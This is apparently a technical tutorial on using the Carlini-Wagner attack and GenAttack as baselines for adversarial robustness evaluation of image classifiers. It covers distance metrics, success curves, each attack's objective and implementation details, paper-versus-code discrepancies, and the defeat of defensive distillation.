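# The Carlini and Wagner attack and GenAttack as baselines for evaluating new adversarial attacks

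## What a comparison between attacks measures

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model misclassify something it had classified correctly. Researchers use attacks to measure how fragile a model is. Papers that propose new attacks include tables comparing them with older ones, often the CW attack and GenAttack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the CW attack, which uses the model's gradients, the derivatives of its output with respect to each pixel. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a genetic algorithm that recombines and mutates candidate images and needs only the scores the model returns. A table that includes both attacks may mix two different problems, two levels of access to the model and two ways of measuring a small change.

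### Images, logits and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and returns one class out of a fixed set. Its last layer computes one number per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits Z₁, …, Zₘ into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / (exp(Z₁) + … + exp(Zₘ))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts the first class. An adversarial example is an altered image that is close to the original by some measure of distance but that the classifier assigns to a different class. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses essentially this definition in its taxonomy of attacks.

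Most of the experiments use three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception v3, the ImageNet network that both papers attack, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels, or 268,203 numbers per image.

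### How to measure a small change

Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and δ = x′ − x for the change. Three distances are in common use:

- L0 is the number of positions i where δᵢ ≠ 0.
- L2 is √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary Euclidean length.
- L-infinity is the largest |δᵢ|.

A claim that one attack causes less distortion than another is meaningful only if it names the distance used. For example, suppose an image has four grey pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7). One attack changes it by (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), which has an L0 of 2, an L2 of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and an L-infinity of 0.4. A second attack adds 0.2 to every pixel, which gives an L0 of 4, an L2 of 0.4 and an L-infinity of 0.2. The second change is smaller in L2 and L-infinity but twice as large in L0.

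L-infinity and L2 distortions are also on very different scales. An L-infinity limit of 0.3, which Alzantot and colleagues set on MNIST, allows an L2 distortion of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. For comparison, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) report in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the median L2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9.

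A smaller problem with L0 is that there are two ways to count changes to a colour image. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, while an earlier attack they compare with counts each colour value separately. Their paper contains one attack for each of the three distances, and "CW attack" without a qualifier means the L2 version.

### Goal and access

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class t, which is usually much harder. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) attacks ImageNet classifiers by painting thin rectangles over about 1% of the picture. With at most 5,000 tries per image, it fooled ResNet-50 on 90.0% of images in the untargeted setting and 20.2% in the targeted one.

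Even among targeted attacks, the measured distortion depends heavily on how the target class t is chosen. Carlini and Wagner compared three rules on MNIST. With the loss function they later chose for their attack, the mean L2 distortion was 3.47 for a random target class. When they attacked every wrong class, the mean was 1.94 if they kept the easiest and 6.03 if they kept the hardest. Whether a new attack with a distortion of 2 improves on the CW attack therefore depends on which rule each evaluation used.

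The setting also includes the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attack can read the model's weights and compute gradients. A score-based black-box attack can only submit images and read back the probability of each class. A hard-label attack, which many authors call "decision-based", gets only the predicted class. A score-based attack can therefore detect progress before the predicted class changes. If a change to the image lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.60, a score-based attack keeps the change, whereas a hard-label attack gets the same class as before and no sign that the change helped.

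NIST gives different reasons for studying the two ends of this range. White-box attacks rest on strong assumptions, but they test a system against the worst case. Black-box attacks are more practical because they use the same interface as ordinary users.

### Two problems under one name

Attacks also differ in what they set out to find. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest distortion that changes the answer. In the targeted form, with C(x) for the class the model assigns, the problem is:

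minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

A fixed-limit attack takes a perturbation limit ε from the experimenter and looks for any success inside it:

find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and C(x + δ) = t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The untargeted forms replace the condition C(x + δ) = t with C(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct class. Published papers use other names for the two problems. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, refer to "optimized" and "constrained" perturbations, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, refer to MinNorm and FixedBudget attacks. Attacks with different access to the model tend to solve different problems. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, describe hard-label attacks in general as minimising distance and score-based attacks as searching within a set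 limit.

The CW attack is a minimum-norm attack and GenAttack is a fixed-limit one, so the main result is distortion for the first and success rate for the second. With no limit on distortion, any working attack should eventually succeed on every image, if only by turning the picture into a real member of another class. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise reporting distortion instead of success rate for unbounded attacks. The reverse applies to fixed-limit attacks. GenAttack stops at the first image within the limit that the model assigns to the target class and does not reduce the change further, so its mean distortion mostly reflects the limit chosen for the experiment.

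A reader cannot calculate an attack's success rate at a given perturbation limit from its mean distortion, or vice versa. For example, on the same five images, attack A might find adversarial examples at L2 distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 10, while attack B finds them at 2.8 every time. The mean distortion is 3.0 for A and 2.8 for B, so B does slightly better on that measure. At a perturbation limit of 2, however, A succeeds on four of the five images and B on none.

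Failures make the mean even less trustworthy, because many authors average only over successes. In Carlini and Wagner's trials against the hardest target class, one loss function that they rejected had a mean L2 distortion of 2.93, compared with 6.03 for the better one. But the rejected function succeeded on only 18% of the images, while the better one succeeded on all of them. The rejected function's mean was low because it included only the few images that were easy to attack.

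### The success curve

The way out is to report the success rate at every perturbation limit instead of at one. Let d(x) be the smallest distance at which an attack fooled the model on image x, or infinity if it never did. Over a set of N images, the curve is:

S(ε) = (number of images with d(x) ≤ ε) / N

For the two imaginary attacks it runs as follows.

| Perturbation limit (L2) | Attack A | Attack B |
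|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The curves cross between 2 and 3, so an author who can choose a single limit can also choose which attack looks better. Each curve also shows the median distortion, which is the limit at which the attack succeeds on half the images. It is 1.5 for A and 2.8 for B.

A minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve from one run per image. The experimenter sorts the resulting distances and counts how many fall within each limit. A fixed-limit attack needs a separate run for each limit. Dong and colleagues use a binary search on each image to find the smallest limit at which the attack still succeeds, so ten search steps require ten runs. The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one limit also succeeds at any looser one. Carlini and colleagues treat any violation of this assumption as a sign of a faulty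 attack, so it is worth checking on a few images.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plot the same information inverted, as the share of images the model still classifies correctly, and use it to rank defences. The curves often crossed. When they changed the distance limit from the benchmark's usual value, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under L2. They also point out that an attack finds only an upper bound on the true smallest distance. A flat, low success curve can therefore mean either a robust model or a weak attack.

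The plot also needs to use the same distance metric for both attacks on its horizontal axis. It is possible to compute the L-infinity size of a perturbation produced by the L2 version of the CW attack, but that attack isn't designed to keep it small.

### Success, distortion, queries and time

A full comparison reports four quantities, and distortion is only one of them.

The success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal within the stated limits. Papers differ in which inputs they count as attacked. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and an untargeted attack fools it on 720 of those. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) divides by the 800 correctly classified images, as Dong and colleagues do for untargeted attacks, which gives 90%. Cinà and colleagues divide by all 1,000 images and count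 the 200 that the model already had wrong as successes at distance zero, which gives 92%. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues also divide by all the images.

A query is one evaluation of the model on one input. White-box attacks also run backward passes to compute gradients, so the fairer unit for them is the propagation, which is one forward or one backward pass. Cinà and colleagues and Scionis and colleagues both count propagations but call them queries, so their figures are not directly comparable with black-box query counts.

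When two attacks have the same success rate, the number of queries they need can often still distinguish them. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) compares its attack, RIBA, with an older one called Square Attack on 9,498 CIFAR-10 images, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Both succeed on every image, but RIBA needs a mean of 107 queries and a median of 50, while Square Attack needs a mean of 147 and a median of 67. The means are more than twice the medians, presumably because a minority of difficult images take a large share of the queries, which is a good reason to report both.

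Running time is the easiest measurement for authors to leave out, and it can change which attack is the better choice. Gupta and colleagues reran two patch attacks on ResNet-50 with a limit of 10,000 queries. IMPACT, which evolves irregular patches, succeeded on 95.8% of images with an average of 839 queries. Patch-RS, which uses random search to place and fill a single patch, succeeded on 92.4% with an average of 1,557. But IMPACT took 22.53 seconds per image, compared with 0.77 for Patch-RS, because its evolutionary search does so much computation between queries. IMPACT is the better choice for attacking a service that charges per query, but testing one's own model on 1,000 images would take more than six hours with IMPACT and about 13 minutes with Patch-RS.

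### The kind of baseline each attack is

The CW attack is a white-box, minimum-norm, targeted baseline measured in L2. Carlini and Wagner offered it as a test for defences, and its natural output is a distance, which measures how little an input has to change when the attacker knows everything about the model. GenAttack is a score-based, fixed-limit, targeted baseline measured in L-infinity, and its natural output is the number of queries it needs to succeed. In the GenAttack paper, Alzantot and colleagues put both attacks in one table, but they compare query counts with those of ZOO, an earlier black-box attack. They include the CW attack only to put the success rates in perspective, with a dash in place of its query count. On CIFAR-10, the success rate is 100% for the CW attack and 96.5% for GenAttack. The 3.5-point difference is roughly what GenAttack loses by working without gradients,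 and it doesn't show which attack makes the smaller change.

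## Running the Carlini and Wagner attack

The CW attack tries to solve the targeted minimum-norm problem in L2, which is to find the smallest change δ that makes C(x + δ) equal the target class t.

Gradient descent, which improves a solution by many small downhill steps, can't handle the problem in this form. The predicted class C(x + δ) stays the same over a whole region of images and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition on the class with a penalty:

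minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The function f measures how far the model is from predicting the target class, and the constant c > 0 weights f against the distance. Szegedy and colleagues used a similar sum in 2013, when they first described adversarial examples. The CW attack differs mainly in its choice of f.

### The logit margin

The L2 attack uses this function:

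f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The difference inside the outer maximum is the logit margin, which is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit. If these logits are 7 and 5, the margin is 2. When the confidence parameter κ is 0, f shrinks with the margin and stays at zero once the target class's logit matches the highest of the others. After that, only the distance term matters, and it pulls the image back towards the original. With a positive κ, f keeps falling until the target class's logit is κ above the highest of the others.

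Suppose a model takes two pixels as input, and the margin near x = (0.6, 0.7) is exactly linear, equal to 2 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ after a change δ. Its gradient is (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and the margin falls fastest in the opposite direction. A move of length d in that direction lowers the margin by 5d, so the smallest change that brings it to zero has length 2/5 = 0.4. That change is δ = (−0.24, −0.32).

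Along this direction the attack minimises d² + c · max(2 − 5d, 0). While the margin 2 − 5d is positive, the minimum lies at d = 2.5c. With c = 0.1, descent stops at d = 0.25, where the margin is still 0.75 and the model still gives the original class. The smallest c that works is 0.16, which puts the minimum at exactly d = 0.4. A larger c doesn't move the minimum, because f is flat beyond that point.

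With κ = 1, the margin has to reach −1, so the distance rises to 3/5 = 0.6. Distortion comparisons should therefore use κ = 0, because a larger κ makes the CW attack look worse than it is.

### The search for c

The right c differs from image to image, so the attack has to search for it. The script *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) starts c at 0.001 and multiplies it by ten until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. On the two-pixel example, its nine default steps would run as follows, assuming descent finds the exact minimum each time and a tie counts as a success.

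| Step | c | Distance | Margin left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 1.99 | fails |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 1.88 | fails |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | fails |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | works |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0 | works |
| 6 | 0.325 | 0.4 | 0 | works |
| 7 | 0.213 | 0.4 | 0 | works |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.39 | 0.05 | fails |
| 9 | 0.184 | 0.4 | 0 | works |

In this example the last five steps gain nothing. They usually help on a real network, because a large c makes the first descent steps lower f as fast as possible and ignore the distance, so descent can settle on a point further away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but the distortion grew with c.

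Without a search for the weight, the result depends largely on the weight chosen. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) applies a CW-type objective to Adult, a dataset of census records, with the same weight for every record. At a weight of 1.0, the attack succeeded on 67% of records with an L2 distortion of 0.85, and at 0.5 it succeeded on 52% with a distortion of 0.45. Neither result measures the model's robustness very well, because a search would have given each record its own weight.

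The search over c is also the main reason the attack is slow. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls the CW attack the state of the art for low L2 distortion but impractical inside a training loop, and proposes a faster attack that doesn't need the search.

### Valid pixels, Adam and restarts

Plain gradient descent can push a pixel below 0 or above 1. Carlini and Wagner prevent this with a change of variables:

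x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh turns any real number into one between −1 and 1, so every value of w gives a valid pixel and the attack can search over w without enforcing limits. The paper also tests two alternatives, clipping the pixels back into range after every step and putting the clipping inside f. The results suggest that the tanh form is convenient but not essential. With the logit margin and random target classes on MNIST, the mean L2 distortion was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside f.

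The tanh change of variables slows the attack on pure black or white pixels, which make up most of an MNIST digit, because tanh is almost flat at those values. In Carlini's script, a black pixel starts at about w = −7.6, and at the default learning rate it probably takes a few hundred steps to become visibly lighter. A run of only 100 iterations on MNIST can therefore make the attack look weak for reasons unrelated to the model.

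The attack uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable using running averages of past gradients. Carlini and Wagner found that plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum reached equally good solutions, but more slowly. Within 1,000 iterations, Adam came to within 5% of the best result 92% of the time, but they still ran 10,000 iterations for each value of c. The script restarts from the original image for each c and keeps the closest successful image found at any point in the run.

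Gradient descent can also get stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small step makes the result worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner therefore restart from several random points near the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far. In an early version of the paper, they report that this lowered the mean L2 distortion by 12%. The published script has no random restarts, so a baseline run with it is probably a little weaker than the attack in the paper.

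### Why the attack uses logits

Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for f on MNIST. One was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which for a target class t is −log pₜ. Two used the logit margin, one with a sharp corner at zero and the other with a rounded one. The other four were different functions of the softmax probabilities.

According to the paper's text, cross-entropy was the worst function, and the best function beat it by a factor of three. In the paper's table of results, however, cross-entropy succeeded on every image, with a mean distortion only about 1.3 times that of the logit margin. Three of the probability-based functions succeeded on only 44% to 55% of images when used with the tanh change of variables and random target classes. The factor of three is therefore not a good estimate of how much worse an attack performs with cross-entropy.

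When the loss uses probabilities, no single c suits the whole path from the original image to the adversarial one. With two classes and a margin m, the target probability is 1/(1 + eᵐ). A small change in m changes this probability by 0.000045 times as much at m = 10 and 0.25 times as much at m = 0. A c large enough to get the search moving is therefore thousands of times too large when the search reaches the boundary between the classes, where m = 0. Carlini and Wagner measured the same effect on real networks, where the gradient of one such loss averaged 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The target logit, by contrast, changed almost linearly along the path.

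They extend this argument to cross-entropy, but it fits less well there, because −log pₜ is steep where pₜ is small. An early version of the paper gives a more convincing reason, which is that cross-entropy favors large changes to the image. The loss keeps falling after the predicted class has changed, so descent finds images that the model misclassifies with great confidence but that lie far from the original. In the two-pixel example, cross-entropy gives the correct distance of 0.4 only if c is exactly 0.32. With c = 1 the minimum lies at about 0.62, and with c = 10 at about 1.03. The logit margin gives 0.4 in both cases, so its result depends much less on how finely the attack searches for c.

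The difference also matters when running the code. Carlini (2016), *nn robust attacks*, the repository that accompanies the paper, is meant for models that return logits, without the softmax. The script for the L0 version raises an error if the outputs look like probabilities. The L2 script has no such check, so if it is given probabilities, it minimises one of the functions that succeeded on only 44% of images in the trials.

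### The L0 version

Gradient descent can't reduce L0, the number of changed pixels. Shrinking one pixel's change from 0.3 to 0.001 leaves L0 unchanged, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to go.

Carlini and Wagner work around this by running the L2 attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels:

1. Run the L2 attack on all the pixels that are still free to change.
2. For each pixel, multiply the size of its change by the gradient of f at that pixel. The product estimates how much the pixel contributed to changing the class.
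3. Freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value.
4. Repeat from the solution just found, until the L2 attack fails. The last success is the answer.

In the two-pixel example, the L2 solution (−0.24, −0.32) lowers the margin by 0.72 through the first pixel and by 1.28 through the second. The attack freezes the first pixel, which contributes less, and runs again. The second pixel must now lower the margin by the full 2 on its own, which takes a change of 2/4 = 0.5. Freezing the second pixel too would leave nothing to change, so the answer is (0, −0.5).

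The gradient in step 2 is worth including because L0 distortion was 1.5 times higher when Carlini and Wagner instead froze the pixel with the smallest change. To save time, the published code (Carlini, 2016, *l0_attack.py*) departs from the description in a few ways. It often freezes several pixels per round, allows 1,000 iterations for each c, and doubles c from 0.001 to at most 2 million.

### The L-infinity version

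The L-infinity distance has a gradient only for the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. Gradient descent reduces the first change but doesn't penalize the second, which can grow. At the next step the second is the largest, so descent reduces it and the first can grow again. The search can oscillate this way without making progress. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) describes a similar failure of gradient descent when the L2 attack is used on networks with a "tropical" layer, which is meant to increase robustness, and suggests a modified attack for these networks.

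The L-infinity version replaces the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The penalty now applies to every change larger than a threshold τ, which starts at 1. If the attack finds a solution with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. Otherwise, it stops. The formula in the paper leaves out the absolute value signs, but an implementation needs them because otherwise the attack could darken pixels without penalty.

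In the two-pixel example, the best L-infinity solution changes both pixels by 2/7, or about 0.286. The threshold falls to 0.314 after eleven reductions and to 0.282 after twelve. No solution fits under 0.282, so the search ends with one between 0.286 and 0.314. An implementation that follows the description literally can therefore overstate the smallest L-infinity distance by up to about 10%.

The best possible solutions under the three distances are:

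| Distance minimised | Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.24, −0.32) | 2 | 0.400 | 0.320 |
| L0 | (0, −0.5) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| L-infinity | (−0.286, −0.286) | 2 | 0.404 | 0.286 |

### The 2016 evaluation

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with the best ones then available. They used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly. They counted an attack as successful if it produced the target class, no matter how much it changed the image. To find the easiest and hardest targets on ImageNet, they sampled 100 of the 1,000 classes.

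The rival attacks were:

- The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount in one step, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest amount that worked.
- The iterative gradient sign method takes many small steps of the same kind.
- JSMA, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, minimises L0 by changing a pair of pixels at a time. JSMA-Z computes its gradients from the logits and JSMA-F from the probabilities.
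- DeepFool is an untargeted L2 attack.

The table gives the mean distortion of successful attacks for random target classes, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | CW | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L0 | CW, L0 version | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | JSMA-Z | 56 | 58 | – |
| L0 | JSMA-F | 45 | 110 | – |
| L-infinity | CW, L-infinity version | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
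| L-infinity | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

DeepFool is untargeted, so on MNIST and CIFAR-10 Carlini and Wagner compared it with their own attack on the easiest target class. The mean distortion on MNIST was 1.36 for the CW attack and 2.11 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.17 for the CW attack and 0.85 for DeepFool. This is a sensible way to measure the smallest change, but it favors the CW attack, which had to run once for each of the nine wrong classes.

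Carlini and Wagner's attacks had a large advantage in L0 and L2 and a small one in L-infinity, where iterative gradient sign came close. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign had a lower mean L-infinity distortion than their attack (0.0078 against 0.0092), although they write that their attacks found closer examples on every dataset and under every distance. They counted JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image, and give no numbers for it, because its search over pairs of pixels would have needed about 2³⁶ operations per step, not because they observed it fail.

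Carlini and Wagner did not publish exact running times because they had optimised some implementations more than others. Their L2 and L-infinity attacks were roughly 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none took more than a few minutes per image.

These results are old, and they describe small networks and a 2015-era ImageNet model without defences. Anyone evaluating a new attack should rerun the CW attack on the same model instead of copying a number from the paper. Even within the paper, the mean L2 distortion for random targets on MNIST is 3.47 in the comparison of objective functions and 1.76 in the final evaluation.

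### Defensive distillation

The evaluation mattered at the time mostly because it showed that the attack defeats defensive distillation, a defence by Papernot and colleagues. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, often 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A second network of the same size then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. The defender sets T back to 1 when using the second network. In Papernot and colleagues' tests, the defence cut the success rate of JSMA on MNIST from over 90% to about 0.5%.

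The defence worked by making the logits much larger. During training, the second network has to produce confident answers even though its logits are divided by 100, so it learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. At T = 1, the softmax then returns almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. The gradients are so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero, so an attack cannot use them to determine how to change the input.

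*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes the same rounding problem for cross-entropy on any classifier with large logits, not only distilled ones, and proposes a loss that doesn't change when all the logits are scaled by the same factor.

The logit margin does not use the softmax. If all the logits in the two-pixel example grow by a factor of 100, the margin becomes 200 and its gradient becomes (300, 400), which has length 500. The smallest successful change is still 200/500 = 0.4. Only the smallest c that works changes, from 0.16 to 0.0016, and the search finds it.

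JSMA, an older attack, could also defeat defensive distillation after small changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, modified it to divide the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax, and simplified how it picks pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images against the distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average, and on 86% against an ordinary network, changing 45 pixels.

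All three versions of the CW attack succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks. On MNIST, the mean L2 distortion for random targets was 2.2, compared with 1.76 without the defence. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.60, compared with 0.33. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is fair because the perturbations remain hard to see, although distortion on CIFAR-10 rose by about 80%. Their stronger evidence comes from varying the distillation temperature T between 1 and 100 on MNIST. If distillation protected the network, the distance to the nearest adversarial example should have grown with T, but the correlation between the two was −0.05.

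Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an undefended network with high κ and tested the resulting images on a distilled one. At κ = 40, nearly all of the images worked. For transfer between two ordinary networks, each trained on half of MNIST, κ = 20 was enough. A high κ therefore makes sense for producing examples that transfer to other models, but it also increases distortion.

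### Settings to report

The CW attack is a family of procedures, so "we ran the CW attack" is ambiguous. The defaults below come from Carlini's L2 script.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Range of c | starts at 0.001, multiplied by 10 until success | If the range ends too early, the attack fails on images it could have fooled |
| Search steps | 9 | More steps find a better c |
| Iterations per step | 10,000 | More iterations usually lower the distortion |
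| Learning rate | 0.01 | A smaller rate is more precise but needs more iterations |
| κ | 0 | A higher value raises the distortion |
| Random restarts | none | Restarts lower the distortion |
| Target class | supplied by the user | Random, easiest and hardest targets give very different distances |

With these defaults, the attack can take 90,000 gradient steps per image, which is why many authors use lower settings. Other software may also have lower defaults that the user doesn't notice. For example, a mailing-list thread, *implementing Carlini-Wagner attack* (2018), lists defaults of five search steps and 1,000 iterations for the CleverHans library. Lower settings are reasonable if the results barely change. An easy test is to double the iterations on a few dozen images and see whether the mean distortion falls.

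κ is in units of logits, so the same value can have different effects on different models. On the original two-pixel model, κ = 1 raises the distance from 0.4 to 0.6, but on the version with logits 100 times larger, it raises the distance only to 0.402.

An evaluation should state both how the target class was chosen and what counted as a success. In targeted mode, Carlini's script counts a success only when the model predicts the chosen class. Scionis and colleagues also run attacks towards a target class, but they use it only to guide the search and count any wrong class reached along the way as a success. For the same run, their rule gives distances that are equal to or smaller than those from Carlini's rule.

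The script also expects pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5. If images are scaled from 0 to 1 instead, every pixel above 0.5 produces an undefined number. When the attack fails, the script returns a uniform grey image without any warning, so an average distance over all returned images will include these failures. In an untargeted run, the model may misclassify the grey image, which then looks like a success with a very large distortion. The experimenter therefore has to record failures separately and classify every returned image again after rounding its pixels to the whole values that an image file can store.

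## Running GenAttack

GenAttack uses no gradients to search for an image that the model classifies as the target class t, within an L-infinity distance ε of the original. It keeps a small population of altered images, queries the model once for each to measure how close it is to class t, and builds the next population from the better images plus random noise.

### One generation

The attack starts with several copies of the original image x. In each copy, every pixel value receives random noise with probability ρ, the mutation probability, and otherwise stays as it was. The attack then repeats these steps, and each round is one generation:

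1. Query the model on every member of the population and compute its fitness, F = log pₜ − log(1 − pₜ). Here pₜ is the probability of the target class and 1 − pₜ is the total for all other classes.
2. If the model assigns a member to the target class, return that member and stop.
3. Copy the member with the highest fitness, called the elite, unchanged into the next population.
4. For each remaining place, draw two parents at random. The chances come from a softmax over the fitness values, each divided by a temperature τ.
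5. Build a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other (crossover). The fitter parent should have the better odds.
6. With probability ρ for each value, add random noise between −αε and αε (mutation). The number α is the mutation range.
7. Clip the child so that no value differs from x by more than ε or leaves the valid pixel range.

Because the elite survives unchanged, the best fitness in the population never falls.

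An early version of the paper by Alzantot and colleagues defines fitness slightly differently, as log pₜ minus the log of the highest other probability. The softmax denominators then cancel, and the fitness is the negative of the logit margin that the CW attack minimises. A score-based attack can therefore optimise almost the same objective as a white-box one, as long as the model returns its probabilities with enough precision. If a service rounds them to two decimals, most target classes start at 0.00 for every member and the fitness can't guide the search. Alzantot and colleagues' published code adds 10⁻³⁰ to each probability to avoid taking the log of zero. When the target probability is far below that, every member has a fitness of about −69 and the choice of parents is random.

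### A worked example

The two-pixel model used above to explain the CW attack has a margin of 2 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. If the model has only two classes, the fitness is the negative of that, −2 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂. The smallest L-infinity change that fools the model is 0.286, so a limit of ε = 0.3 leaves a small region of solutions. Take a population of four, with α = 1 and τ = 0.3:

| Member | Change | Target probability | Fitness | Chance per draw |
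|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.20, −0.10) | 0.269 | −1.00 | 68.9% |
| B | (0.10, −0.25) | 0.214 | −1.30 | 25.3% |
| C | (−0.15, 0.05) | 0.148 | −1.75 | 5.7% |
| D | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.047 | −3.00 | 0.1% |

No member has reached the target class, so the attack keeps A and draws parents for three children. Suppose the first pair is A and B. The child takes each pixel from A with probability 0.689 / (0.689 + 0.253) = 0.73. If it takes the first pixel from A and the second from B, its change is (−0.20, −0.25) and its fitness is −0.40, which is better than either parent's. Suppose mutation then adds −0.14 to the first pixel. This gives −0.34, which is outside the limit, so clipping sets it to −0.30. The child's fitness is now −0.10 and its target probability is 0.475.

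If this child is the best of the new population, it becomes the next elite. A mutation of −0.04 to the second pixel of one of its copies would give (−0.30, −0.29), with a fitness of 0.06 and a target probability of 0.515. The attack would return that image at once, even though its largest change would be 0.30 and 0.286 would have been enough.

Crossover helped here because A and B had useful changes in different pixels. But the same member can be drawn twice, and in 47% of pairs both parents are A, so the child is just A plus mutation. At τ = 0.1, the default in GenAttack's own run script, that share rises to 91%. GenAttack then works much like a random local search around its best member, and crossover matters only when several members have nearly the same fitness.

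### The crossover formula as printed

In the paper, a child takes each value from the first parent with probability

F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

The formula gives the better parent a larger share of the pixels when both fitness values are positive, but F is negative whenever the target probability is below 0.5. For example, parents with target probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05 have fitness values of −1.39 and −2.94, so the better parent passes on only about 32% of the pixels, since 1.39 / (1.39 + 2.94) = 0.32.

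A target probability above 0.5 counts as success and ends the attack, so the formula is only applied to negative values and always favours the worse parent.

An implementer could make the same mistake when choosing parents. The early version of the paper says only that the attack normalises the fitness values into a probability distribution. Dividing each value by the total would give D, the worst member in the example, a 43% chance of being selected per draw and A only 14%.

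The published code has neither problem. It computes the parents' softmax probabilities, s₁ and s₂, and takes each value from the first parent with probability s₁ / (s₁ + s₂). For target probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, the better parent supplies 99.4% of the values at τ = 0.3 and all but about one in six million at τ = 0.1. The published results therefore presumably come from the rule in the code. A reimplementation that follows the printed formula would still make progress, since the elite survives, but it is probably a weaker baseline.

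### Other differences between the paper and the code

The algorithm in the paper clips each new member to the perturbation limit. The code stores the noise unclipped and clips only the images that it sends to the model, so the −0.34 in the worked example would remain −0.34 in the population. The returned image still stays within the limit. But once a pixel's stored noise has drifted far outside the limit, changing that pixel at all takes several mutations in the other direction.

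The paper also tests only the fittest member for success, while the code tests every member. This matters with the fitness used in the code, because the fittest member can fail when another succeeds. Suppose one member has a target probability of 0.35 and no other class above 0.30, and a second has a target probability of 0.40 but another class at 0.45. The second is fitter, but only the first fools the model. Under the early definition of fitness, the fittest member always succeeds if any member does.

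The initial noise also differs, ranging up to αε in the paper and up to ε in the code. In both, each pixel receives noise with probability ρ, so at ρ = 0.05 only about 39 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image differ from the original at the start.

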